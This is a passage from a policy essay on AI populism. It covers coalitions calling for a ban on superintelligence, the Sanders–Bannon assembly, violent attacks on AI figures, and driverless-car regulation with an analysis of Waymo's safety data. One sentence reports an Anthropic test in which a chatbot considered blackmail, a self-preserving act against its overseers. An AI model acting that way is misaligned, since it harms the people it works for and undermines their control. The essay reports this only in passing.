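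The statement drew broad support partly because it settles so little. Signatories did not have to agree on who decides when scientists have reached a consensus, or on how to make other countries comply. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the institute's reasons, starting with economic displacement, followed by lost freedoms and national security, and ending with "even the possibility of human extinction". Leave voters in 2016 similarly did not have to agree on what leaving the EU meant, and British politicians then spent more than three years arguing about it.

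The institute also overstated its support. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence, but the poll had found that 5% supported the present unregulated development of AI. Some of the other 95% may have wanted only modest rules, or had no opinion.

In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute gathered unions, religious groups and conservative organisations in New Orleans to agree on 33 principles, which it published in March as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The declaration repeats the ban on superintelligence and adds that AI systems must have an off-switch and must not copy or improve themselves without human control. Seven of the principles are about keeping humans in charge, but the word "extinction" does not appear in the declaration. Most of the other principles are populist in origin, and include shared prosperity, no bailouts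 for AI companies, protection of family bonds, labels on AI-made content and criminal penalties for some executives.

| Date | Text | Central demand | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Six months without training more powerful models | Not named, though the letter warns of losing control of civilisation |
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety statement | Treat the risk as a global priority | The subject of the whole sentence |
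| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | A ban until science and the public approve | Last in the list of harms published with it |
| March 2026 | Pro-Human AI Declaration | The same ban, as one of 33 principles | Absent |

As the coalition widened, the word became less prominent and the demand became stricter. Campaigners who care about what governments do should prefer that to a more prominent word and a looser demand. Leicht's fear of capture would be better founded if the ban had disappeared, or if the institute had begun to trade it away for one of the other principles.

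*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists endorsers from every side of the debate, including PauseAI; ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI; the actors' union SAG-AFTRA; the American Federation of Teachers; and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, also lists Bannon, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

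In polling published with the declaration, 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, more than agreed with any other principle, and 77% agreed that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI. Respondents could agree that humans should be in control without giving anything up, but the result may still help campaigners. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, in which the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. People who are unmoved by warnings of extinction may still dislike losing control, and campaigners can talk about control without misrepresenting what they fear.

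### The Pro-Human Assembly

The coalition met again in Washington on 15 September 2026, three days after Dario Amodei called for slower development. The Future of Life Institute organised the event, called the Pro-Human Assembly, and nearly 300 people filled a hotel ballroom, according to an NPR report carried by WKAR, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). The billed speakers included Liz Shuler, leader of the AFL-CIO trade-union federation, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn and the Archbishop of San Francisco, according to The National's *Bernie Sanders and former Trump adviser to join AI event in Washington* (2026). Curi (2026), in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, expected Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic a week earlier, to join them. Parents of children who had died by suicide after talking to chatbots also attended.

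Sanders spoke about jobs, as he usually does, and said AI could eliminate tens of millions of them (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). But his main proposals addressed the risk that AI will surpass human intelligence and escape human control. He and Representative Greg Casar of Texas planned a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until there were clear safety rules. He also wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Chinese President Xi Jinping, who was due at the White House the following week. Scripps News' *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* quotes him comparing superintelligence to nuclear weapons as a threat to humanity.

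The comparison explains why he wanted a treaty, but it makes the proposal look more workable than it is. Inspectors can look for enriched uranium and missile silos, while a company can train a model inside a building that looks like any other data centre. The nuclear powers also already had the bombs when they negotiated, and knew their effects.

Bannon spoke next and told the audience, "We're not doomers," although he had signed the superintelligence statement. He did not repeat Sanders's fear that machines could escape. Instead, he talked about arrogant executives and accused the companies of using the crisis to build "a moat, a cartel". He wanted the president to act alone because Congress would take too long. He also wanted to cut China off from American chips and expel Chinese nationals from AI laboratories.

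Sanders and Bannon agreed about the oligarchs (Curi 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*) but proposed opposite policies on China. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" China from the whole AI ecosystem before turning to rules at home. This disagreement has to matter more to existential-risk campaigners than either man's opinion of billionaires, because a ban has to bind Chinese developers too. A treaty also needs some exchange between the two countries, at least enough for inspectors to check that both have stopped.

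The concern about extinction survived the conference mainly in the speech and planned bill of a democratic socialist, and it received less attention in the coverage. In The Mining Journal's *The rise of AI populism* (2026), the former labour secretary Robert Reich wrote that the two men demanded a stop to AI, its data centres and the risks to jobs "and even to the human species". The column then turns to workers' shrinking share of the economy and uses AI as its main example in an argument against the rich.

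What happened in government gives Leicht some support. Elizabeth Warren, the Democratic senator from Massachusetts, backed a pause on advanced AI the next day. But Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had already rejected a moratorium, arguing that China would overtake the United States, and Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". Meanwhile, the House was due to vote on a bill to protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. Leicht had predicted this kind of law, which responds to voters' anger about AI without reducing the risk of losing control of it. Bannon's approach achieved no more, since the accord that Trump signed with six companies two weeks later was voluntary and did not include a slowdown.

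A defender of the coalition could fairly say that the power bill was coming anyway, because voters had been complaining about data centres for over a year, and that the Assembly at least put a ban on superintelligence before the same politicians. Whether the ban goes further is now up to the new Congress, where it would face the same obstacles as the FRONTIER Act.

### Paid persuasion

Safety groups now spend large sums to reach the public. ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views across all its videos in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, while one video it paid an established creator to make received 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month on such content. Its separate advertising campaign in five states may cost up to $8 million.

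Opponents have used this as Leicht predicted. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' hostility to the technology. But that hostility shows up in polls by organisations unconnected to the campaign, and the industry's critics can point to the much larger sums that AI companies and investors spend on politics. So far politicians show no sign of having stopped believing in the backlash, and several ran for office on it in November.

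The style of the material may do more damage than the sponsorship. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI risk, described one about a chatbot that had considered blackmail during an Anthropic test. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper. It then reached 10 million views. Even though the detail came from the paper, a viewer who later reads it may well decide that safety campaigners exaggerate, and may extend that judgement to the researchers.

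### The attacks of April 2026

In early April 2026, somebody fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councilman, and left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". *AI populism's warning shots* reports that Gibson had recently approved a data centre in his district, and that a crowd had booed him when he promised it would bring 300 jobs. The note makes the grievance fairly clear, but not who fired the shots or whether they had other motives.

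On 10 April somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Within two days they arrested two more people, aged 23 and 25, on suspicion of shooting at the same house, then released them while the investigation continued. The pair reportedly had no connection to the first suspect, and their motives are unknown. Neither attack injured anyone.

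The first suspect appeared in court on 8 July, when a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, where prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) says that new details about his mental health emerged that day. No court had yet tested the allegations.

He reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years in PauseAI's public chat group. He also wrote online about existential risk, and a blog in his name discussed Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In one post, he called AI executives psychopaths who were "gambling with your future and the lives of your children". These writings make it likely that fear of AI influenced his choice of target, but they cannot show that he would have been peaceful without that fear.

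PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, as did most safety researchers, including some of Altman's harshest critics. But on Reddit and Instagram, people joked about the attack, and one asked where to contribute to the bail fund. Transformer compares these commenters to the admirers of Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in December 2024. Such comments are weak evidence of public opinion, since a few thousand people can fill a page, but many people posted under their full names and evidently did not expect their friends to mind.

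### Whether the warnings fed the anger

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the incendiary language of "doomers" for the attack on Altman's home. But Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Transformer notes that the same literature about superintelligence helped inspire him to found OpenAI. Executives have also spent years predicting mass unemployment, and one of Sanders's most popular videos about AI consists largely of clips of them doing so. If frightening predictions cause violence, as Lehane's charge assumes, the industry shares some of the blame.

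Sun does not hold safety writing or critical journalism responsible for attacks, but thinks they are an expected result of telling a country that AI threatens it, especially in inflammatory language. She has a point about the language. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to run its public engagement in 2025 and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language and had meant that people would want to shut the race down.

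However, millions of people have watched videos about extinction, and almost none have attacked anybody. Transformer adds that decades of warnings about climate change have not produced a wave of attacks on oil executives. The parallel is imperfect, because few climate activists say everyone will die within a few years, but it counts against the idea that alarming messages reliably make people violent.

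The existential-risk argument also contains a reason against violence. If competition drives the race, harming one executive won't stop it, because his company or a rival will carry on, and the campaign for a treaty will lose its reputation. Populism offers less protection against violence because it blames particular people. The suspect's post combined existential-risk campaigners' view of the stakes with populists' view of who is to blame. Anyone who builds an alliance will present both messages to the same audience, and has a duty to say, often and plainly, that the remedy is political.

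Supporters of a coalition believe that organising makes violence less likely because it gives angry people something else to do. That is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The suspect had for some time taken part in the discussions of an organised group whose rules forbid illegal activity. Gibson's attacker may also have had a local campaign to join.

### The radical flank effect

A movement's extreme members can help its moderates or harm them, which researchers call the radical flank effect. Extreme members can help by drawing attention to the issue and making other activists look reasonable. Social Change Lab studied Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads in 2021 to demand home insulation. The public disliked the blockades, but the group credits them with making insulation a prominent issue, and more moderate organisations then won policy changes. In a later study,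 Rogers and her colleagues surveyed about 1,400 British adults before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of the protests also became slightly more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group.

Those protests were disruptive but peaceful. Rogers told Transformer that violence can tarnish a whole movement. Leicht argues that moderates benefit only if the public sees them as clearly separate from the radicals, which he thinks is unlikely when the same donors fund both. He notes that the AI safety field suffered from its links to Sam Bankman-Fried, a donor and cryptocurrency founder who went to prison for fraud. Most Americans could not identify the head of Anthropic in October 2026, so few are likely to know the difference between PauseAI and the Center for AI Safety.

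AI safety activists' most confrontational tactics have mostly been lawful. In 2025, Michael Trazzi went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he found a one-day protest too easy to ignore. The same year, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat said to come from a senior member of Stop AI, a protest group. Stop AI and PauseAI both responded by condemning violence.

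There is no clear sign that the April attacks hurt the moderates. In Quinnipiac's polls, opinion of AI was about the same in September as in March. But these polls do not measure opinion of safety groups, and the Hugging Face break-in in July changed the debate so much that it could easily have hidden any damage.

### Working together on one demand

PauseAI US addresses the fear of capture by keeping its demand fixed while its membership changes. De Simone says the group welcomes people who are worried about AI for any reason, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. A screenwriter and a computer scientist can then march for the same pause without agreeing about why. This rule would easily have allowed the October 2025 statement, but not an alliance at the Assembly, where Sanders and Bannon could not both have signed a proposal about China.

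The alliance may be better suited to blocking laws than to creating and maintaining them. People who disagree about nearly everything can still vote against the same bill, which is how the two camps won in the Senate in 2025. But existential-risk campaigners eventually need governments to set up a new regulatory system, with inspectors and a list of what companies may not build, and to keep it running for decades. Each allied group would then have to accept particular rules and defend them after its own grievances had been met.

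Existential-risk campaigners could still gain a good deal from narrower cooperation with populists. States that are free to pass stricter laws can experiment while Washington is deadlocked, and unions and churches have members in districts where AI safety researchers have no presence. If campaigners keep their own organisations, publish who pays for what, and refuse deals that would sacrifice the ban they want, they risk little by asking for help. Merging into a single anti-AI movement would be much riskier, because people who joined over jobs and electricity bills would far outnumber the campaigners and would be entitled to choose the demands.

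## Laws that would keep driverless cars off the road

Driverless taxis are an obvious target for people who feel that nobody asked them about AI, because the cars are visible on the street and city councils have a good deal of power over streets but little over chatbots. But researchers have better evidence that these cars are safe than they have for most other AI products. Opponents may be wrong to target the cars, either because the cars would do more good than a ban would, or because stopping them does nothing about the larger dangers of AI.

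Most of the argument concerns Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Waymo has about 4,000 driverless vehicles in 15 cities, up from 700 in early 2025. It also cites a February Pew poll in which 71% of Americans said they would be at least somewhat uncomfortable riding in a self-driving car.

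### The Minneapolis ordinance

Minneapolis council member Robin Wonsley (2024) recalls in *Ward 2 Updates* that hundreds of Uber and Lyft drivers went to City Hall in the autumn of 2022 to complain about their pay. The council passed a minimum pay rate in March 2024, and the state legislature then set its own. In November 2025 Waymo began testing a handful of cars in the area, with people at the wheel. Wonsley said driverless cars could undermine what the drivers had won, according to MinneapoliMedia's *Minneapolis Moves to Regulate Driverless Vehicles Before Waymo Arrives*.

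Mass Transit's *Bill to smooth arrival of Waymo, other self-driving vehicles* describes a Republican state bill to allow driverless cars and stop cities from setting their own limits or fees. A rival bill, backed by labour groups, would have banned driverless cars until an advisory board had studied their effects, and required a human operator in every vehicle. Neither bill passed, so Wonsley and three colleagues proposed a city ordinance, "Workers Drive Minneapolis".

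It would have required every company running driverless taxis to get a city licence and put a "safety monitor" in the driver's seat. The monitor would have needed a driving licence and immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator, and the company would have had to pay them at least the minimum wage. The rule would have taken effect in October 2027.

Wonsley said that nearly 10,000 ride-hailing drivers in Minneapolis could lose income. One driver, Maurice Washington, who had driven for 12 years, nine of them full time, asked the council not to leave drivers behind, according to Mass Transit's *There's one more chance to speak on plan requiring human monitors*. Wonsley also made a populist argument, saying that drivers and their families are invested in the city and that "Big Tech companies are not" (CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council votes to pass "human monitor" ordinance for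 driverless rideshares*). Opponents pointed to Waymo's safety record. Council member Elizabeth Shaffer complained that the sponsors would not wait for a full research report (FOX 9's *Minneapolis approves requiring person inside driverless vehicles*).

The council passed the ordinance by 7 votes to 6 on 1 October 2026, and Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it the next day. In his veto letter, quoted in FOX 9's *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (2026), he called it a "backdoor ban" and wrote that it ignored the matters a city should regulate, such as kerb space, emergency response, insurance and privacy. He also mentioned disabled people whose drivers had cancelled because of a wheelchair or a service animal, and riders who feared assault by a driver. On 15 October supporters got seven of the nine votes they needed to override him, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails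 to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). Wonsley said they would try again.

The mayor was probably right about the effect. An Uber driver supplies the labour and the car. A company that had to pay a monitor and also buy the car, its sensors and its software would have higher costs than Uber and no obvious advantage, so it would stay away. Wonsley denied that the ordinance was a ban and said it would put robotaxis and ride-hailing drivers on a level playing field. But it would have protected drivers by keeping a competitor out, and created few if any jobs for monitors.

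The monitor is also a weak safety measure, because people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs them to intervene. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety operator at the wheel was streaming a television programme on her phone. The rules on the mayor's list would do more for safety, although he had not written them either.

The mayor said that Americans once had lift operators and no longer do. The comparison supports the drivers' main point, since automatic lifts did replace the operators.

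### Congress and the states

Josh Hawley proposed a national version in September 2025. His draft required a "human safety operator" behind the wheel of every autonomous vehicle at all times, according to *MAGA Conservatives, Unions Want To Crush Driverless Trucks* (2025) in the libertarian magazine Reason. In an interview that month he gave safety and the jobs of people who drive for hire as his reasons (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin's *Lawmakers want driverless vehicle rules in transportation bill* (2025)). He appears never to have introduced the bill. In March 2026 he and the Democrat Tammy Baldwin introduced a narrower bill that would keep human inspectors on railway tracks while letting railways slowly add automated inspection (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Senators Hawley and Baldwin Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026)).

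Other members of Congress want to override the states. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, published a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act in January 2026. It would pre-empt state laws that keep driverless vehicles off the road. Unlike Latta's bills of 2017 and 2021, it covers trucks, and it would let companies build them without cabs. A lawyer quoted in FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* said it would cut the patchwork of state rules "to tatters". The Teamsters, the main truck drivers' union, also want any federal law to cover trucks, according to the Miami Herald, presumably so that they can add an operator requirement. CCJ's *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks* describes a federal bill that contains one.

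The Teamsters have had more success with state legislatures than with governors. In California, Gavin Newsom vetoed bills requiring a human operator in heavy driverless trucks in 2023 and 2024, and Jared Polis vetoed a similar bill in Colorado in 2025. Like Mayor Frey, both are Democrats. Colorado's legislators sent Polis another version in May 2026, after dropping a clause that would have let voters decide whether to ban driverless trucks, according to Land Line's *States move to slam brakes on self-driving trucks*. In Massachusetts, the Teamsters have backed state bills that would require an operator, and Boston councillors proposed an operator requirement for their city and a study of the effects on workers in 2025.

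The union went to court after failing to get a law in California. Teamsters California sued on 5 August 2026, according to the R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026). Carscoops' *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs* (2026) reports the union's claim that 200,000 jobs are in danger. That figure is an estimate of how many drivers could be affected, not a forecast of how many will lose their work.

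| Place | Proposal | How far it got | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis | Monitor in every driverless taxi | Passed 7–6; vetoed; override failed | MPR News |
| Colorado | Licensed driver in autonomous trucks over 26,000 lb | Vetoed in 2025; sent to the governor again in 2026 | Land Line |
| Alaska | Human operator in autonomous trucks over 10,000 lb | Passed the House by May 2026 | Land Line |
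| Missouri | Driverless vehicles allowed; no city limits | Passed the House; no final Senate vote | Land Line |
| Washington DC | Driverless taxis allowed, with a cap | Failed 3–3 in committee | FOX 5 DC |

Some proposals are narrower. Alabama's Senate voted unanimously to require a driver in trucks with oversized or overweight loads, as the state's transport department had requested, according to Land Line's *Lawmakers scramble as driverless truck debate reignites*. The requirement reflects a judgement about one difficult kind of load, and it would protect few jobs.

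Unions have been more successful at stopping laws that would allow driverless cars. Teamsters Local 639's *DC TEAMSTERS, LABOR COALITION DEMAND CITY COUNCIL REJECT ANTI-WORKER WAYMO BILL* (2026) lists seven states where such bills had failed that year, including New York, Illinois and Washington. The union cites these failures as proof that the cars are unpopular with voters. But most bills fail, and some of the seven may have failed for lack of time.

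### Washington DC's capped alternative

Washington DC already requires a person at the wheel when companies test self-driving cars. In May 2026 Charles Allen, a Democratic member of the DC Council, introduced a bill to let driverless taxis carry passengers under strict conditions. The first draft would have charged $6 million for a three-year permit, required 250,000 miles of testing, capped each company's fleet at 200 vehicles until 2028 and taxed companies 15 cents a mile, according to Reason's *D.C. Wants To Charge Robotaxis $6 Million. Unions Still Say No* (2026). Half of the tax would have funded public transport and half would have helped drivers find other work (JGL Law).

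Eighty-one members of the public and representatives of organisations testified on 13 July. Two of them had reasonable but conflicting interests in driverless cars. Crystal Middleton told the council that she drove for Uber and Lyft for five or six hours after a nine-hour shift as a security officer, because she needed the money for groceries and her phone bill. Conner Cummings, speaking for a disability charity, said that many autistic people would be more comfortable without a stranger in the car. WTOP News' *'Job killer', independence creator* (2026) reports both testimonies.

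Allen then rewrote the bill to set a citywide limit of 800 vehicles and give Uber and Lyft drivers the right to organise and bargain collectively, which federal law normally denies them because it treats them as self-employed. He argued that cities had let Uber and Lyft in without rules and should not repeat the mistake (FOX 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028*). On 12 November the bill failed in committee on a 3–3 vote. Ibrahim, in the *Reason* article *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs*, says the main reason was concern for existing workers.

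The opponents also gave other reasons. Janeese Lewis George, the mayor-elect, said the city should not be a "guinea pig", and members worried about motorcades and protests. All said they wanted driverless cars eventually. The unions' position was less clear. In July Jaime Contreras of 32BJ SEIU, which represents many security officers and cleaners, said his union supported innovation that created good union jobs. After the vote he said that if it were up to him, robots would never get through the city, though he accepted that the technology was here (FOX 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). Concessions may not win over people who would prefer no driverless cars at all, as Jasmine Sun's definition of AI populism would predict.

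The Minneapolis ordinance drew more attention, but DC's committee did more for drivers by leaving an old law in place. As a result, DC still has no driverless taxis, but it also has no fund for drivers and no new bargaining rights.

### Evidence on safety

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the best independent study and comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund. Until 2025, companies had to report almost any contact involving a self-driving car, even a scraped undercarriage, whereas people never report about half of their crashes to the police. To make the records comparable, the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police in each case. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.

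They then compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Excluding motorways, which Waymo did not use, its cars covered about 50 million miles and the human drivers about 222 billion. Waymo had 64 crashes, 68% fewer than the 200 or so expected at the human rate. It had 14 crashes that injured somebody, 81% fewer than the 75 or so expected.

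The study has several weaknesses:

- Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars, so there were fewer people to injure.
- Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, against 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Waymo may have driven more on slow streets, where crashes do less harm, and no mileage data exist to adjust for this.
- Results varied by city. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes.
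- Waymo's three crashes with cyclists gave a slightly worse rate than the human one, but three is too few to mean much.
- The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so the study does not compare Waymo with a careful driver.

None of these seems large enough to erase the difference. For example, the severity of seven Waymo crashes was unknown, but counting all seven as injury crashes would still leave Waymo's injury rate about 70% below the human rate. The paper had not yet been through journal review, but earlier studies using other methods had reached similar results.

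The study covered too few miles to show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. It found no deaths, but at the human rate the cars would have been in only about one fatal crash in 50 million miles. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes. People have since died in crashes involving Waymo cars, including a January 2025 crash in San Francisco in which a speeding driver hit a line of stopped traffic.

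Waymo's own research covers over five times as many miles. Ibrahim reports that its analysis of more than 271 million miles found 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, 93% fewer that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. Given the cyclist figure, the three crashes in the institute's data were probably a misleading sample. Waymo has an interest in these numbers, and even the independent researchers had to rely on the company for its mileage. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so nobody can say whether their cars are as safe. Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, lost its California permit in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

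Crash rates also leave out some failures. In Austin, Waymo cars illegally passed school buses and blocked emergency vehicles during a mass shooting, and in Santa Monica one hit a student, according to Land Line's *Recent incidents in Texas show need for AV laws*. The student was nine and had minor injuries. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 to stop its cars from illegally passing school buses, after an earlier update had failed to do so. That month a power cut switched off traffic lights in San Francisco, and stalled Waymos blocked streets until the company suspended its service. In Denver, a Waymo drove through a farmers' market as vendors were setting up (KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers seek new rules for driverless cars*).

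State school-transport directors estimate that human drivers illegally pass school buses tens of millions of times a year. Unlike human drivers, thousands of cars running the same software can all make the same mistake on the same evening, though they can also all receive the same correction. The evidence therefore justifies strict rules on emergencies and school buses and the power to suspend a fleet, but not a ban on safety grounds, at least for Waymo.

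### Lives saved and jobs lost

The number of deaths that driverless cars would prevent in a year depends on three figures:

deaths avoided = miles replaced × human deaths per mile × proportional reduction

If the 10,000 ride-hailing drivers in Minneapolis average 10,000 miles a year, including the miles between passengers, they drive 100 million miles a year in total. That average is a reasonable assumption. San Francisco has about twice the population of Minneapolis, and its transport authority estimated about 570,000 ride-hailing miles on a typical weekday in 2016, or some 200 million a year.

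The institute's data imply about 2.2 fatal-crash involvements per 100 million miles on city streets. This slightly overstates deaths, because a fatal collision between two cars counts twice. There is no reliable figure for the reduction in deaths, so this estimate uses 80%, close to the study's figure for injuries. The city would then avoid about 1.8 deaths (2.2 × 0.8) and about 120 injury crashes a year.

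Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, and the Office of Rep. Bob Latta's *Latta Introduces Legislation to Safeguard Autonomous Vehicles* gives the number of deaths as nearly 40,000. A third of all driving would correspond to about 13,300 of those deaths, and 80% of that is about 10,700.

| | One city's ride-hailing | A third of US driving |
|---|---|---|
| Miles replaced a year | 100 million | 1.1 trillion |
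| Deaths at the human rate | 2.2 | 13,300 |
| Deaths avoided, 80% reduction | 1.8 | 10,700 |
| Deaths avoided, 40% reduction | 0.9 | 5,300 |
| Driving jobs at stake | Up to 10,000, many part-time | None to about 4 million |

The range for national job losses is wide because it depends on whose driving the machines replace. About 4 million Americans drive for a living, but heavy trucks and buses account for only about a tenth of the miles driven. Machines could do a third of American driving without replacing any professional drivers if they replaced only people driving their own cars. But companies have good reason to start with paid driving, because removing a paid driver saves them money. The job losses would therefore come before most of the lives were saved.

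This makes the drivers' case in a single city stronger than advocates of driverless cars admit. The federal transport department values preventing a death at a little over $13 million when it judges road projects. At that value, preventing 1.8 deaths a year is worth about $23 million, or $2,300 for each of 10,000 drivers. A full-time driver could easily lose more than that in a year. The deaths prevented in one city therefore don't settle the question, though fewer injuries, cheaper rides and independence for people who cannot drive also count in favor of driverless cars and may well outweigh the drivers' losses.

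The balance is different at national scale, where preventing 10,700 deaths is worth about $140 billion a year by the same measure, or about $35,000 for each of the 4 million people who drive for a living. Nobody would receive that sum in cash, but its size suggests that the country could afford to treat displaced drivers generously and still be better off.

The national estimate extrapolates far beyond the study, which covered one company's taxis on city streets, not trucks on motorways. Driverless cars might also add traffic. Brian Wivell of a transit workers' union told the DC Council that they would encourage people to live farther from work. If they travelled 125 miles for every 100 human-driven miles they replaced, at a fifth of the human death rate per mile, they would reduce deaths by 75% instead of 80%. Extra traffic is therefore a stronger objection because of congestion than because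 of deaths.

### How fast drivers could lose work

In WTOP News' *Future of driverless vehicles, robotaxis to be debated by DC Council* (2026), unions say that Waymo took nearly 30% of San Francisco's ride-hailing market in 20 months and that drivers' pay has fallen in most cities with driverless cars. The claim about pay comes from a press release, and pay can also fall because Uber changes its rates or more people sign up to drive. The change is slower nationally, so although a driver in San Francisco can reasonably be alarmed, one in Minneapolis has years to prepare. Rogelberg cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that robotaxis will have about 8% of the American ride-hailing market by 2030, up from under 1% in 2025.

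Marissa Tuell, a senior manager of autonomous-vehicle policy at Lyft, told the DC Council that cash machines had not eliminated bank tellers and that robotaxis and drivers would work side by side. But tellers also sell accounts and solve customers' problems, so banks still had work for them after machines took over handling cash, whereas a driver who no longer drives has little left to do for the passenger. Teller jobs also fell later, once customers moved to banking on their phones.

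### Extinction risk and the power to refuse

Banning driverless cars would not reduce the risk of extinction from AI, since Alphabet, which owns both Waymo and Google DeepMind, could still train its next model. A hostile AI capable of overpowering humanity would have better options than seizing a few thousand taxis, though a person ready to brake would offer some protection if it tried.

Supporting a ban could set existential-risk campaigners back. They ask governments to restrict an AI system until its makers show that it is safe. Driverless cars have come closer to meeting that demand than any chatbot, because companies tested them with people at the wheel, had to report crashes to a federal agency, and in Waymo's case published their mileage for outsiders to check. If campaigners joined a movement to block the cars, opponents could fairly say that no evidence would satisfy the campaigners.

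The best reply is that refusing one product preserves society's ability to refuse others. Wonsley came close to this argument when she said she wanted rules that put "workers and local government in the driver's seat". On this view, people who never refuse a technology company lose the habit of refusing, and riders soon depend on a service that seemed optional when it arrived. A city that wins a dispute over taxis would gain experienced organisers and the confidence to oppose a more dangerous technology.

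Ride-hailing gives this argument some support, because cities found it much harder to regulate Uber once customers were used to it. But it also shows that a city can end up with less power than before if the rest of the state thinks its refusal is unreasonable. In 2016 voters in Austin kept a rule requiring fingerprint checks for drivers, and Uber and Lyft left the city. A year later the Texas legislature overrode the rule, and both companies returned. Minnesota's Republican bill, Missouri's bill and the SELF DRIVE Act would all take the same kind of decision away from cities.

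The skills learned in campaigns against driverless cars may not transfer to existential-risk politics either. A city council controls its own streets, but existential-risk campaigns need national governments to act together, and nobody has shown that a fight over driverless taxis in Minneapolis makes that more likely.

California's treatment of Cruise is a better example of the power to refuse. The state had made the company's permit conditional, so regulators were able to withdraw it when a car injured someone and they lost confidence in Cruise. General Motors abandoned the business about a year later. Allen's bill would have given DC a similar power, and the city's Chamber of Commerce objected that officials could impose new caps permanently.

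A populist can still argue that a community may refuse a safe product simply because it does not want it. That argument is fair for a casino or a supermarket but weaker for driverless cars, because a ban would also decide for pedestrians, who never consented to the risk of being killed by a drunk driver.

### Protecting drivers without a ban

A tax on each driverless mile can raise money for displaced drivers, but DC's rate of 15 cents would not raise much. If 800 cars each covered 50,000 miles a year, the tax would bring in $6 million. Mondaq's *Hearing On D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits And Concerns* (2026) gives the number of gig workers in the city as about 35,000. Half the revenue, shared among them, would come to about $85 each, which would not pay for a useful training course.

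A higher rate could do more once robotaxis had replaced most drivers. In the Minneapolis example, 50 cents a mile on 100 million miles would pay each of the 10,000 drivers $5,000 a year. Companies could probably afford it. Minnesota requires them to pay ride-hailing drivers at least $1.28 a mile and 31 cents a minute with a passenger on board, so a company that no longer pays drivers would still save money after the tax. The payment should fall over several years, since it is meant to cover a transition, not to support former drivers permanently.

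New South Wales did something similar when it legalised Uber. From 2018 passengers paid a levy of A$1 a trip to compensate people in the taxi trade. Most of the money went to owners of taxi licences, who were not always drivers. Any American scheme would need to pay people according to how much they had driven, and Uber and Lyft already hold those records.

The Institute for Progress' *Testimony on Washington DC's Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act* recommends taxing all ride-hailing miles alike, whether or not a person is driving. This makes sense as a way to reduce congestion, because a human-driven Uber takes up as much road as a Waymo, but less sense as a way to help drivers, who would pay part of the cost of their own replacement. The institute also wants DC to raise its cap on autonomous vehicles to at least 600 and publish targets for raising it further.

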